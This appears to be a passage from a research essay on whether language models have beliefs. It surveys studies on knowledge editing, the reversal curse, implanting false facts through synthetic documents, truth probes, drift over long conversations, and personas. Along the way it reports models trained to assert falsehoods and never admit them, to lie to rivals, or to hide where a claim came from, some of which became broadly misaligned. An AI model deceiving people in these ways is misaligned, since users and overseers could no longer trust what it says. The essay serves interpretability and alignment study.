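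An edit could pass the test of generality without changing a belief. Every rewording of the question about Darrieux contains her name, and the activations for the name will probably resemble *k* each time. The edit may therefore just make the model produce "English" whenever "Darrieux" appears.

Liu and colleagues tested for such reflexes by adding "not". They edited models with sentences such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" or with the negated versions, then asked the models to complete both forms. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B produced the new word after edits with AlphaEdit, a leading method, on two collections of facts:

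| Edit | Prompt | Multi-Counterfact (%) | Wiki-Counterfact (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| is English | is | 95.6 | 65.4 |
| is English | is not | 73.1 | 4.2 |
| is not English | is not | 96.0 | 64.2 |
| is not English | is | 83.0 | 36.2 |

On Multi-Counterfact, adding "not" to the edit or the prompt made surprisingly little difference. It mattered more on Wiki-Counterfact, where a model edited with the plain sentences gave the new word after "is not" only 4.2 per cent of the time, compared with 64.2 per cent after edits with the negated sentences. Liu and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they describe a complete collapse on all four of their collections. They also made 2,000 edits to each model, so accumulated damage may explain some of the failure to distinguish negated sentences from plain ones.

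They then asked edited models whether the new statements were true. After AlphaEdit, Qwen2.5 7B completed 86 per cent of the Multi-Counterfact sentences with the new word but got only 31 per cent of the true-or-false questions right. So in many cases the model would finish a sentence with the new word, such as "English", but reject the same sentence when asked to judge it.

Edits also spread poorly to facts that follow from the new one. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) found very low scores on logically related facts, though only with versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019.

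These failures show that success on paraphrases is weak evidence that an edit has changed what the model believes. They don't show that the original model had separate states for completing and judging a sentence, because the edit may have added a shortcut beside a state that used to do both jobs, without changing that state.

### The reversal curse

Ordinary training can also change a model's answer to one question without changing its answer to the reversed question. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that a model trained on "A is B" often can't produce A when given B, a failure called the *reversal curse*. For example, a model might learn that the fictional Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey through Time* but be unable to name the film's director.

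The name "reversal curse" is slightly misleading, because swapping A and B in "A is B" doesn't always give a sentence that follows from the original. For example, "roses are flowers" doesn't imply "flowers are roses". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines the test by a relation and its inverse, such as "directed" and "was directed by".

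The curse remains when models learn a new fact in only one order. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained models on many facts in both orders, to teach them that the relations were reversible, and on other facts in only one order. Models trained by ordinary next-word prediction scored close to zero when asked for the one-order facts in reverse. Models use information much more flexibly when it is in the prompt than when it is only in the weights.

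The failure seems to come from word order in the training data, not from a poor grasp of inverse relations. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that training on both orders largely removes it. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a small model's success rate from near zero to 50 per cent by changing the training data in another way. A model is therefore unlikely to fail in this way on a well-known fact that appears in both orders in its training data.

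Coda-Forno and colleagues also looked inside models that had overcome it. They trained Gemma 3 4B to fill in missing words by placing a copy of each passage with a blank before the full text. The model then reversed 45 per cent of the facts about fictional celebrities if the blank sometimes covered the name that the reversed question would ask for, and none if it never did.

The model's activations for the two directions of a fact were no more alike than its activations for unrelated facts, though they should have been if the model had stored each fact once. A classifier also couldn't tell whether a step in the activations went from a fact to its reverse or to an unrelated fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the training probably created a separate entry for each direction.

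This would be a real example of why answers that change together need not come from one stored item, since the same training made both answers available but stored them separately. The evidence isn't conclusive, though. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared activations just before the model named the film in one case and the director in the other. Those activations would differ somewhat even if both answers came from one stored item. They also tested only for simple linear connections between the two directions.

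### Implanting a fact with documents

*Synthetic document finetuning* makes a much broader change than weight editing. Researchers describe a world in which a false claim is true, have a language model write thousands of documents from that world, and train the target model on them. Slocum and colleagues used it to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. The facts were of four kinds:

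| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the model's training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |

For each fact, the researchers generated 40,000 documents, including news articles, academic papers and textbook passages, and mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages. They compared the results with those of two other methods, prompting and AlphaEdit. For prompting, Claude wrote twenty persuasive sets of instructions and the researchers used the best. For AlphaEdit, they broke the description of the false world into many one-sentence edits.

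The tests of generality were practical tasks, questions about consequences and rough numerical estimates, such as the oven code and bakery budget for the cake fact. Prompting and document training usually got the model to use the false fact, but worked less well on practical tasks involving egregiously false claims. AlphaEdit often changed one aspect of a fact but not the rest.

In one practical task, a model had to improve a program for trading shares. The implanted claim was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices based on the Fibonacci sequence. The model that had been trained on documents making this claim built the supposed effect into its code and cited the invented researcher credited with discovering it. However, the task included a strong hint, a remark that traders seem to place orders at certain percentage levels.

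The breadth of the training makes this result harder to interpret. Slocum and colleagues changed how varied the documents were while keeping their number at 40,000. Paraphrases of a single description were about as good as varied documents at changing answers to direct questions, but much worse at changing answers to indirect ones. So training can change a model's direct answers without changing much of the rest of the belief's profile. Varied documents may connect one stored fact to more tasks, or teach the model separate habits for different tasks.

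Some of the results favour a shared state. All the documents were in English, but the models gave the false answers just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. The practical tasks also looked quite unlike the documents. A very small change to the weights, along a single direction in each table it touched, implanted the facts strongly if training went through the documents ten times. Such a small change has less room for separate entries, although a model has many such tables.

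For a more direct test, researchers could implant 450°F with varied documents, then correct only the model's answer to one direct question. If its oven code and bakery budget also went back to using 350°F, they would very likely depend on the same internal state as that answer.

### Whether the model is pretending

A model might use an implanted false fact because it is playing along, so Slocum and colleagues pressured the model in several ways. They told it that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the implanted claim, and had Claude argue against the claim over four turns of conversation.

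Prompted models often gave up the false fact under this pressure. Models trained on documents usually kept it, unless the fact was egregious. Longer reasoning made little difference. When the researchers had Qwen3 32B reason for up to about 1,200 tokens, it changed its position partway through in at most 10 per cent of cases. The researchers suggest that current training may not teach models to question what they believe.

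Evidence in the context was more effective. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the true facts, the model's belief in the implanted facts fell substantially. But a search that returned the false account also persuaded the original model, so this doesn't show that the implanted beliefs were especially weak.

To compare implanted beliefs with pretence, the researchers asked the original model to pretend that a false fact was true. It did so until they asked it to scrutinise its reasoning or put it in a situation where the false answer would harm someone. In the harmful situations, models trained on documents kept the false answer much more often, at least for subtle facts and events before the end of the training data.

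The way training presents false statements can also affect whether a model acquires something like a belief or only plays a role. Labelling every training document as synthetic and false had little effect, except on egregiously false claims. But when the researchers trained a model on conversations that instructed it to pretend, it stopped giving the false answers once those instructions were removed.

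Smith and colleagues point out that implanting a belief doesn't remove the difficulty of identifying one. To find out whether the training worked, researchers need the same tests they would use for any other belief, and role-play or sensitivity to context could still explain the model's answers.

### Probing the implanted facts

Slocum and colleagues also trained a truth probe on general knowledge and applied it to pairs of statements about each implanted fact. They counted a success when the probe marked the implanted statement as true and the original one as false. Prompting and document training both succeeded most of the time, except with egregious facts.

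Prompting passed this test, which is striking because prompted models so often dropped the false fact when challenged. A truth probe measures the model's activations while it processes one input, so its result can be the same whether or not the belief would survive an argument.

The researchers then used a stricter method, which they call adversarial probing. A standard probe checks whether implanted facts look true along a direction found from other sentences, while an adversarial probe searches for any direction that separates implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts they hadn't implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out.

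These probes could pick out most of the implanted falsehoods. After document training, they failed on all the events later than the end of the training data and on three of the five earlier events. But the later events are a weak test of implanting, because many of the false versions were already plausible to the original model.

A model could represent an implanted fact in an unusual way and still believe it. The true implanted facts help rule out the possibility that a probe merely detects synthetic training. But when the researchers examined one probe, it seemed to rely partly on how normal a statement was. The synthetic documents used words for surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have detected that a fact came from surprising documents, which doesn't mean the model doubted it.

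### Two laws of gravity

For one of the egregious facts, Slocum and colleagues trained a model on documents from a world where gravity follows an inverse-cube law. Under this law, doubling the distance between two objects cuts the force between them to an eighth, rather than to a quarter as under Newton's law. The model used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems, and its beliefs about gravity even affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers asked it to critique a text that stated the inverse-cube law, it could identify the law as false.

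The wording of the request may have helped. In Slocum and colleagues' examples, the researchers told the model that the text came from another model with some false beliefs, which gave it a reason to look for an error. But a model with an implanted falsehood about a vote in Kansas received the same request, objected to another detail and repeated the false result. The request probably works better for gravity because the model had already been trained on so much text about Newton's law before it was trained on the new documents.

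The model probably doesn't have a single belief that gravity follows an inverse-cube law. It rejects the claim when asked whether it is true, which counts heavily against believing it, and none of the usual explanations for denying a belief, such as wanting to hide it, seems to apply. The model could have a single belief in Newton's law if it treats physics problems as part of a game. The experiments on harmful situations don't rule this out, because the clear difference between trained and pretending models was for more plausible facts.

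A representationalist could say that the model has two beliefs. On this view, the documents added the inverse-cube law without erasing Newton's, and the model uses the older law when asked for a critique. This explanation makes predictions beyond the two answers we already have. The model should also get planetary orbits right while critiquing a text, and correcting its answers to physics problems might leave its critiques unchanged.

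Schwitzgebel would call this a case of in-between belief, and I think that best describes what the model does. An evaluator can use this description to predict the wrong law in calculations and the right one in critiques, without assuming anything about how the model stores them. The more promising explanation is that the model stores both laws, but this needs evidence from inside the model. Researchers could look for a change to the activations that removes the inverse-cube law from the calculations, then check whether it also affects the critiques.

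### Answers that should have stayed the same

If training a model on documents about cakes also changes what it says about Harry Potter, the training has changed more than a belief about cakes. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) report side effects of this sort. They trained chat models on synthetic documents describing unusual behaviours, such as self-promotion. They then asked the models whether various people, companies and products were real or fictional, and measured the probability the models gave to "real".

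For Qwen3 14B, the probability that Harry Potter is real rose from 1 to 55 per cent. For the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, it rose from 3 to 53 per cent. Neither was related to the documents. Nutter and colleagues call this *reality drift*. The drift suggests that the training partly changed something general, such as how readily the model treats any name as real.

They reduced the drift by *grafting*. They trained the version of the model from before chat training, recorded how its weights changed, and added those changes to the finished assistant. Harry Potter's probability then rose only to 25 per cent. With five implanted false facts, grafting avoided 73 per cent of the drift on made-up things, though the false beliefs were somewhat weaker, scoring 82 instead of 93.

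Slocum and colleagues put a special tag at the start of every training document, which also reduces drift. Without the tag and the ordinary web pages, their models tended to bring up the implanted subject where it didn't belong. For example, a model trained on false claims about an ALS drug might mention the drug when asked about careers in health policy. The tag and the web pages made this rarer but didn't eliminate it.

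Two ways of training a model to give the same answer can also have different side effects. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used recent events for which a model strongly preferred the true outcome. One dataset contained instructions to give the false outcome and never admit that it was false. The other described a world in which the false outcome had happened, along with its consequences. Both datasets made the model misaligned, meaning that it behaved badly in other ways, but to different degrees. Two models that give the same false answer may therefore have quite different internal states.

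### Facts the model never trained on

Sutradhar and Roger's method trains a model to treat whatever is in a marked slot as true. This avoids part of the problem with broad training because the test facts were absent from the training documents. Training therefore can't have rewritten a separate entry for each answer about them. If changing one sentence in the slot changes the model's code, advice and estimates, those responses have a common cause.

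The cause, however, is a sentence in the context. Several mechanisms could each use it to produce their own response, as with the patient profiles in Smolin and Wilder's experiments. The experiment shows that one sentence can control many responses, but not that the model first forms a single belief from it.

On simple questions, the belief rate for unseen facts rose from 0.09 to 0.65 with 100 training facts, and to 0.86 with 10,000. The gain came mostly from having many different facts, since using more than about 100 documents per fact helped little. The model seems to learn a general habit from examples.

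Under push-back, these models gave up a false fact more often than models with the fact in their weights did, but less often than the original model did with the fact in its prompt.

Sutradhar and Roger also tried to stop the model from citing the slot, as it sometimes did with phrases like "the provided facts state". They used reinforcement learning that rewarded a response only if it acted on the fact and never named the slot or the instructions as its source, even in its reasoning. The belief rate rose, and on some tests it matched that of models trained on the individual facts.

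But the reward was almost the same as the measure of belief. A model could earn it by learning not to mention the slot, while still treating the fact as something it had to go along with. Sutradhar and Roger say that this makes their behavioural results harder to trust. The kitchen assistant's score on the ten tests would also be harder to trust as evidence of a belief if its developer had trained it on those tests.

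They therefore looked for a sign of disbelief that the reward didn't cover. They used the Jacobian lens, which turns activations into words, to measure how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the middle layers. These words appeared strongly when the original model processed a false fact and weakly when their trained models did. They were about as weak in a model that had learned the fact from documents. This is evidence against the idea that the trained models were internally marking the fact as false. It doesn't show that they believed it, because a model can use a claim without marking it as true or false.

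### Swapping one part of the activations

Researchers can make even narrower changes by editing activations while a model processes a single sentence. *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot* does this with its stories about Anna and the cup to locate the part of the activations that carries the colour and the part that selects between Anna's view and reality.

For the colour, the researchers ran the model on two stories with different colours. Just before the model answered, they copied a small slice of the activations from one run into the other and changed nothing else. A search procedure adjusted the slice until copying it reliably changed the answer to the other story's colour.

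They then checked whether the models use the same slice for two ways of describing a belief. Some stories stated that Anna believed the cup was blue. In others, the model had to infer a character's belief from what the character had seen. A slice found with one kind of story also worked on the other, with 74 to 97 per cent of its usual effect in the models that hadn't had chat training. Because each search used only one kind of story, this is better evidence of a shared state than a change produced by training on both would be. But the two slices, which had eight dimensions each, had only about three in common.

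The researchers used stories with the word "believes" to find the part that selects a view. In the one model they tested with paraphrases, that part still worked with "reckons" and "is convinced". In another model, removing the part that selects Anna's view reduced accuracy on questions about her belief from 96 per cent to zero. Removing a random part of the same size had almost no effect.

The experiments also show why a probe alone can mislead. Using the activations for the colour word, a probe could perfectly classify the colour as Anna's belief or the real one. Yet the slice that controlled the colour affected both kinds of answer almost equally, so the probe had detected information that the slice didn't use to separate them.

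*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, 2026) found that a part of the activations that controls answers about beliefs can also control answers about fiction, past or future times, and what would have happened under different circumstances. Steele also found a part that changed what a model inferred without making the same change to what it reported. A test of reports alone would have missed this effect.

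All these colours came from the text, and most of the beliefs belonged to characters. The results show how a model keeps track of a claim and whose claim it is, which is part of what it would need to have beliefs of its own. They don't show that its standing knowledge about cakes uses the same slot.

### Competing answers

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, studied what happens when a model's knowledge conflicts with its prompt. For example, a user might cite an encyclopedia that gives New York as the capital of France, then ask for the capital. The model reasons before giving a final answer. The researchers treat the representations of Paris and New York that arise during this reasoning as competing beliefs, and the final answer as an action.

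To measure how strong each belief is, they take the activations from each layer and position and insert them into a separate run, where the model has to describe them in words. They count how often each city appears in the descriptions. For a belief *b* during a piece of reasoning *g*, the *belief dominance* is:

BD(*g*, *b*) = (number of activations whose description mentions *b*) / (number of activations tested)

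If 120 of 200 descriptions mention Paris and 50 mention New York, the scores are 0.6 and 0.25, and Paris leads by 0.35.

The measure responds to more than whether a word appears in the prompt. In Gemma 3 27B, the true answer typically led by 0.45 when the prompt contained no rival answer. Mentioning a rival in a neutral sentence reduced that lead to 0.34, while asserting that the rival was correct put the rival ahead by 0.35. The model's final answers tended to match whichever belief was dominant.

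To test for a causal link, the researchers took activations that encoded the losing answer and added them repeatedly during the reasoning. On questions of fact, this shifted the gap between the two answers' scores in the intended direction in 67 to 85 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the answer they were strengthening. Chance would be 50 per cent. A shift counted even if the model still gave its original answer.

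These activations may be closer to concepts than to beliefs, since a representation of New York doesn't contain the claim that New York is the capital of France. Adding it could just make the model more likely to write "New York". Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also measured the effect on only one decision at a time, whereas a single belief should affect many. Researchers could strengthen "New York" in the same way and ask where the French parliament meets and where the French president works. They could also ask for the capital of Japan. If the model drifts towards New York there too, they have strengthened the word rather than a belief about France.

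## Whether a belief survives a change of conversation or role

Every new message changes a model's activations by adding to the context, so this doesn't require editing the model. Suppose the kitchen assistant spends a long conversation agreeing with a user who bakes everything at 450°F, then answers 450°F when the user asks about cakes. Its weights haven't changed, so they still store whatever they stored about cakes before. But the assistant may have stopped believing that cakes bake at 350°F for the rest of that conversation.

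### Truth readings during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, followed a truth direction through whole conversations, mostly in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They used yes-or-no questions, with "yes" and "no" correct equally often. Generic questions covered basic science, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and plain facts about the model, such as whether it is a large language model. Other questions concerned the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (Qualia are the felt qualities of conscious experience.)

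The researchers gave the model each question twice, once with "Yes" already in its reply and once with "No", and recorded its activations as it processed that word. They trained a probe on the generic questions to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The probe's readings show how the model represents an answer, whether or not it would have chosen that answer.

When the researchers told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of every real answer, its accuracy on general facts fell from 99 to 11.8 per cent. Their first probe's readings also reversed, so that wrong answers scored higher than right ones. The probe may have learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. The researchers therefore trained a new probe on questions asked both with and without the opposite-day conversation, always labelling the factually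 correct answer as true.

They summarised its readings with a *margin*:

margin = Σ<sub>i</sub> [φ(*q*<sub>i</sub>, *a*<sub>i</sub>⁺) − φ(*q*<sub>i</sub>, *a*<sub>i</sub>⁻)]

Here *a*<sub>i</sub>⁺ is the correct answer to question *q*<sub>i</sub>, *a*<sub>i</sub>⁻ is the incorrect one, and φ is the probe's score before it is converted to a probability. Suppose the correct answers to two questions score 3 and 1, and the incorrect ones score −2 and 0. The margin is (3 − (−2)) + (1 − 0) = 6. If a conversation changes the first question's scores to −1 for the correct answer and 2 for the incorrect one, the margin becomes (−1 − 2) + (1 − 0) = −2. A negative margin therefore means that the incorrect answers have a higher total score than the correct ones, though the correct answer may still score higher on some questions.

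The researchers then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not produced, as if it had. One was a published exchange about a model's consciousness. In the other, the model described the spiritual power of chakras, the energy centres of some Indian traditions, and ended up calling itself a god. The margin for generic questions stayed positive in both, while the margin for questions about the conversation's own topic became negative. The model's accuracy changed in a similar way:

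| Questions | No conversation (%) | After consciousness (%) | After chakras (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Facts about the model | 90.0 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | 0 |

The scoring for the first conversation counts denials of consciousness as correct, which some philosophers would dispute. The answers about chakras are less disputable. The stability of the generic facts is slightly weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers chose a layer where the probe still worked on such facts after these conversations. But the difference between generic and topical questions appeared in every layer where the probe worked on generic facts at all.

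The readings flipped in a similar way when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the readings switched back and forth with the speaker. Stories changed the readings far less than the conversations did. After the model had apparently written a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, its readings for questions about the story hardly changed. They changed somewhat more when the story was about a conscious language model named Gemma.

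The effect of an intervention can also depend on the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues found another direction, just before the model's answer, that normally pushed it towards "yes". On questions about chakras, adding activations along this direction had the expected effect when there was no earlier conversation, but pushed the model towards "no" after the chakra conversation. On questions about consciousness, the effect was much the same with or without an earlier conversation. Researchers therefore can't assume that an intervention tested at the start of a conversation will work the same way later. Because this direction came from a different point in the text than the flipped truth readings, the experiment doesn't show that those readings caused the model's answers.

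### Sentences that should make no difference

Text that has nothing to do with a claim can also change a truth probe's reading of it. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, measured this in Llama 2 and OLMo models, which are small and old by today's standards. They gave the models a premise, such as "Four children are playing in some water", followed by a hypothesis, such as "The children are wet". The *premise effect* is the change that the premise makes to the reading of the hypothesis:

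premise effect = *p*(*h*; *q*) − *p*(*h*)

Here *p*(*h*) is the probability the probe gives the hypothesis alone, and *p*(*h*; *q*) is the probability it gives the hypothesis after the premise. The researchers then replaced the premise with an unrelated sentence or random characters, and divided the size of the resulting change in probability by the premise effect. A score of 0 would mean that irrelevant text made no difference.

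In Llama 2 7B, one probe trained on science questions without premises responded sensibly to relevant premises. It gave hypotheses an average probability of 0.50 on their own, 0.78 after a supporting premise and 0.24 after a contradicting one. But its score was 1.04 for random characters, which means they typically moved the probability about as much as a relevant premise did, and 0.90 for unrelated sentences. Training the same kind of probe on examples with premises reduced these scores to 0.52 and 0.58, which are still high for text that should have no effect.

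If a truth reading changes late in a conversation, an evaluator should check whether an unrelated conversation of the same length changes it too. The generic questions provide part of this check for Gemma. If the chakra conversation had simply disrupted the probe, the readings for the generic questions about vacuums and sound should have worsened as well.

Schouten and colleagues also varied whether the prompt described a premise as correct or incorrect. In the later layers of OLMo, the version trained to follow instructions was more sensitive to this description than the original version. They suggest that such training makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with its own assessment. This might help explain why replayed conversations are so effective, since much of their text is assertions in the model's own voice.

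To test for a causal effect, the researchers changed the activations of Llama 2 13B while it processed a premise, moving them towards "false" along the truth direction. The probe's readings fell by up to about ten percentage points for hypotheses that followed from the premise, and rose for hypotheses that the premise contradicted. Whether the model represents one sentence as true or false therefore affects how it represents later ones, which is some evidence that the model uses the direction. However, the researchers measured the effect only on the probe's readings, so we don't know how much the intervention would have changed the model's output.

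### If the belief changed

A reading may flip because the model's belief has changed. If so, the new belief should last beyond the exchange that produced it and influence other tasks in the same conversation. It should also persist if the model is asked to stop pretending, but it need not carry over to a new conversation.

Models revise their predictions in response to evidence in the context. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave a small Llama model a thousand random numbers averaging 300, then numbers averaging 700. Its predictions quickly moved to the new average. They also became more spread out for a while, as we would expect from someone unsure what had just happened. It seems natural to call this a change of belief, but a conversation in which the model declares itself a god contains no comparable evidence.

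The readings from the scripted argument are hard to explain as changes of belief, because they reversed whenever the other copy spoke. A person who argues both sides of a question in turn doesn't normally come to believe each side while defending it.

The evidence for changes of mind is better in longer conversations about ethics and politics. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their positions, gave them something to discuss or read, and asked again. After ten rounds of debate on moral dilemmas and safety, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7 per cent of cases. The models had argued for a particular side, so some may have just kept arguing for it. But Grok 4 also changed 27.2 per cent of its political positions after long reading, which gave it no side to defend. Its actions, such as which option it selected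 to complete a task, changed in 23.3 per cent of cases. A change of belief should affect both stated positions and actions, but the similar rates don't show that the same positions changed in both measures.

### If the model is playing a part

A model that is only playing a role should still have its original belief and use it when the role doesn't require otherwise. It should give up the claims it makes in that role fairly easily when challenged, and it shouldn't rely on them in unrelated reasoning.

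Lampinen and colleagues favour the role-play explanation. In the scripted argument, the readings changed with the speaker, and a conversation could have an effect even if the model hadn't written it. The second point is weaker evidence, because a model could also form a genuine belief by reading a transcript of what it had apparently said. The small effect of the stories fits role-play better. The model produced unusual claims in both cases, but in the story it did so as an author, not as someone who held them.

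Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested role-play more directly in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Charles Darwin, and wrote false claims that each figure would have accepted, such as that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light. When they used only instructions to set the role, the model identified itself as the figure every time, but its truth readings for these claims hardly changed.

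They then compared three kinds of training. Some models learned from a few hundred answers in character. Others went through Open Character Training, a longer process meant to instil a personality and outlook. The rest learned to give bad medical advice, which makes a model behave badly on other subjects too (*emergent misalignment*). The researchers scaled the truth readings so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They also challenged the models' false claims with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and asked questions whose answers depended on those claims.

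| Training | Rise in truth reading | Claims defended (%) | Claims used in reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14 | 35 |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62 | 70 |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56 | 82 |

The comparison isn't exact, because the misaligned model faced different claims, including denials of historical atrocities. But the gap between the two kinds of character training is large, and both produced convincing characters. The models trained on in-character answers defended 65 per cent of the claims that were true both in the figure's time and today, so they didn't give in to every challenge. They often retracted a false claim while still speaking as the figure, which shows that a model can keep up a role without keeping the beliefs that go with it.

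This seems to conflict with the flips in Gemma, where a conversation was enough to reverse the truth readings. The difference is more likely to come from what the prompts contained than from where the readings were taken. The chakra conversation contained many assertions about chakras, while the instructions for Darwin mainly described his identity and period. Sturgeon and colleagues took their readings from statements in the user's message, whereas Lampinen's team used answers in the model's own reply, but placing the statements in the model's reply gave much the same results. Researchers could test whether repeated assertions matter by having the model, as Darwin, argue for the aether over several turns before they take the readings.

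*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that current measures can't distinguish a model that believes a claim from one that is role-playing the belief. Even good tests may not separate the two, because a model playing someone who would defend the claim and reason from it will do both if it plays the role well.

### If the direction no longer means truth

The flip may also be an artifact of the probe. If so, a different probe should still separate true from false answers on the same topic in the same conversation.

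Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, used a game in which the prompt gives the value of a flag as 0 or 1, and the model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the false one. He trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. A truth probe trained only on conversations with allies then had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, an almost complete reversal. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations.

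When the model talks to an ally, the true value is always also the answer it should give, so those conversations can't determine which of the two a probe learns to detect. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*. When the model talks to a rival, the two are opposites. In another experiment, with Llama 3.1 8B, two probes were both perfect on conversations with allies but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals. An evaluator would have reported a flip with the first probe and almost no change with the second.

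These results show that the activations can still contain the truth when a reading flips. They don't show that the model uses the truth, and the successful probe may only have found a copy of the flag's value, which was in the prompt. That probe also had about twice as many training examples.

The opposite-day training in the Gemma experiments separates the truth from the answer the model should give, but probably not from what the speaker believes. Someone playing the opposite-day game still knows that sound can't travel through a vacuum, so the speaker believes the true answer in all the training conversations. The probe may have learned to detect what the speaker takes to be true. This would explain why the readings flipped for chakras but not for basic science, since a mystic can accept ordinary physics. It would also explain why the readings alternated during the scripted argument.

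To find out whether a model keeps track of the truth when a speaker is mistaken, researchers could train a probe on conversations with several mistaken speakers, labelling each answer by whether it is actually true. They could then test the probe on a new speaker with a different false belief. If the probe worked, the model would still be keeping track of the truth separately from the speaker's view. If it failed, the model might be representing only the speaker's view, or the probe might be too simple.

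Other experiments suggest that one direction may not be enough. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth worked on the others, but did poorly on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, and on statements that followed an instruction to play a dishonest person. Sarfati and colleagues found that the activations for different averages in their number task lay along a curve. A probe trained to separate two neighbouring averages worked less and less well on averages further along the curve, although the model represented those too. If the activations for truth also lie along a curve, a conversation could move them to a region where the original direction no longer works.

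For Gemma, a lasting change of mind seems the least likely explanation. The other two could both be true, because a direction that tracks the speaker's view would flip whenever the model played a character with different views. The reading would then be accurate, but we would still have to establish whose belief it reflected.

### Whose belief it is

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers assigns beliefs to the *thread*, the sequence of processing that carries a conversation's memory forward. He calls them "quasi-beliefs", which leaves open whether they are real beliefs. He doesn't assign them to the model, because people who use the same model can have very different conversations with it. He doesn't assign them to the hardware either, because one conversation may run on several machines and one machine may run many conversations. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?*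 recounts his comparison of the thread to an online shopping cart, which is real although it exists on computers in many places.

Treating a thread as a single believer is harder to defend when a service switches models partway through a conversation. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) gives an example in which Claude had to rhyme with "grab it". The word "rabbit" was already active before Claude began the new line, and attention carried it forward until the line ended. A different model taking over two words into the line would receive the text but not the plan, and might end the line with "habit". It would have to rebuild all its internal states from the transcript. Chalmers would still count one believer here, which fits poorly with the view that beliefs are internal states.

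Beckmann and Butlin also describe the interpretationist view of the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, who attribute beliefs and desires to the instance. On their view, the instance wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and also has any goals that the prompt gives it. But an instance can drift far from this description without being instructed to. Some users report that after long conversations a model presents itself as a newly awakened being, which Chalmers calls "Aura". Beckmann and Butlin argue that we would predict its behaviour better by treating Aura as having beliefs and desires of its own. Goldstein and Lederman could reply that an instance may change its beliefs over time, as people do, but they would still have attributed the wrong desires to it.

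Beckmann and Butlin therefore add the *persona*, a stable character that a model can return to, to the list of candidates. They distinguish personas from shallow roles such as Darwin, which the ordinary assistant can play without changing persona. In a small experiment, they took a conversation in which Qwen3 32B had adopted a persona like Aura. They kept the text the same but shifted the stored activations from the model's earlier turns towards the normal assistant. When asked ten times who it was, the unedited model described itself as a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the edited one described itself as a language model every time. The persona depended on internal states carried over from earlier turns as well as on the text.

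They consider two ways to treat personas as believers, and don't choose between these and the plain instance. A believer could be one persona within one conversation, so that a change of persona brings a new believer. But the new persona inherits everything the old one learned. If a user has said that her oven runs hot, the new persona, Aura, can use that information as easily as the assistant could, which looks more like one believer changing character than two believers.

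Alternatively, a persona could be a single believer across all of a model's conversations. But those conversations share no memories. If two users give the same persona conflicting accounts of a recent event, it may believe a different account in each conversation. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person who believes different things at different times. The comparison is imperfect, because a person's later beliefs normally develop from the earlier ones.

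*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes an experiment in which researchers trained the model on documents stating that a certain claim is false but that Qwen3 believes it. The model then acted as if it believed the claim when its instructions identified it as Qwen3, but not otherwise. This fits the idea that a persona can have beliefs of its own, but the model could instead have an accurate belief about how a character called Qwen3 would behave.

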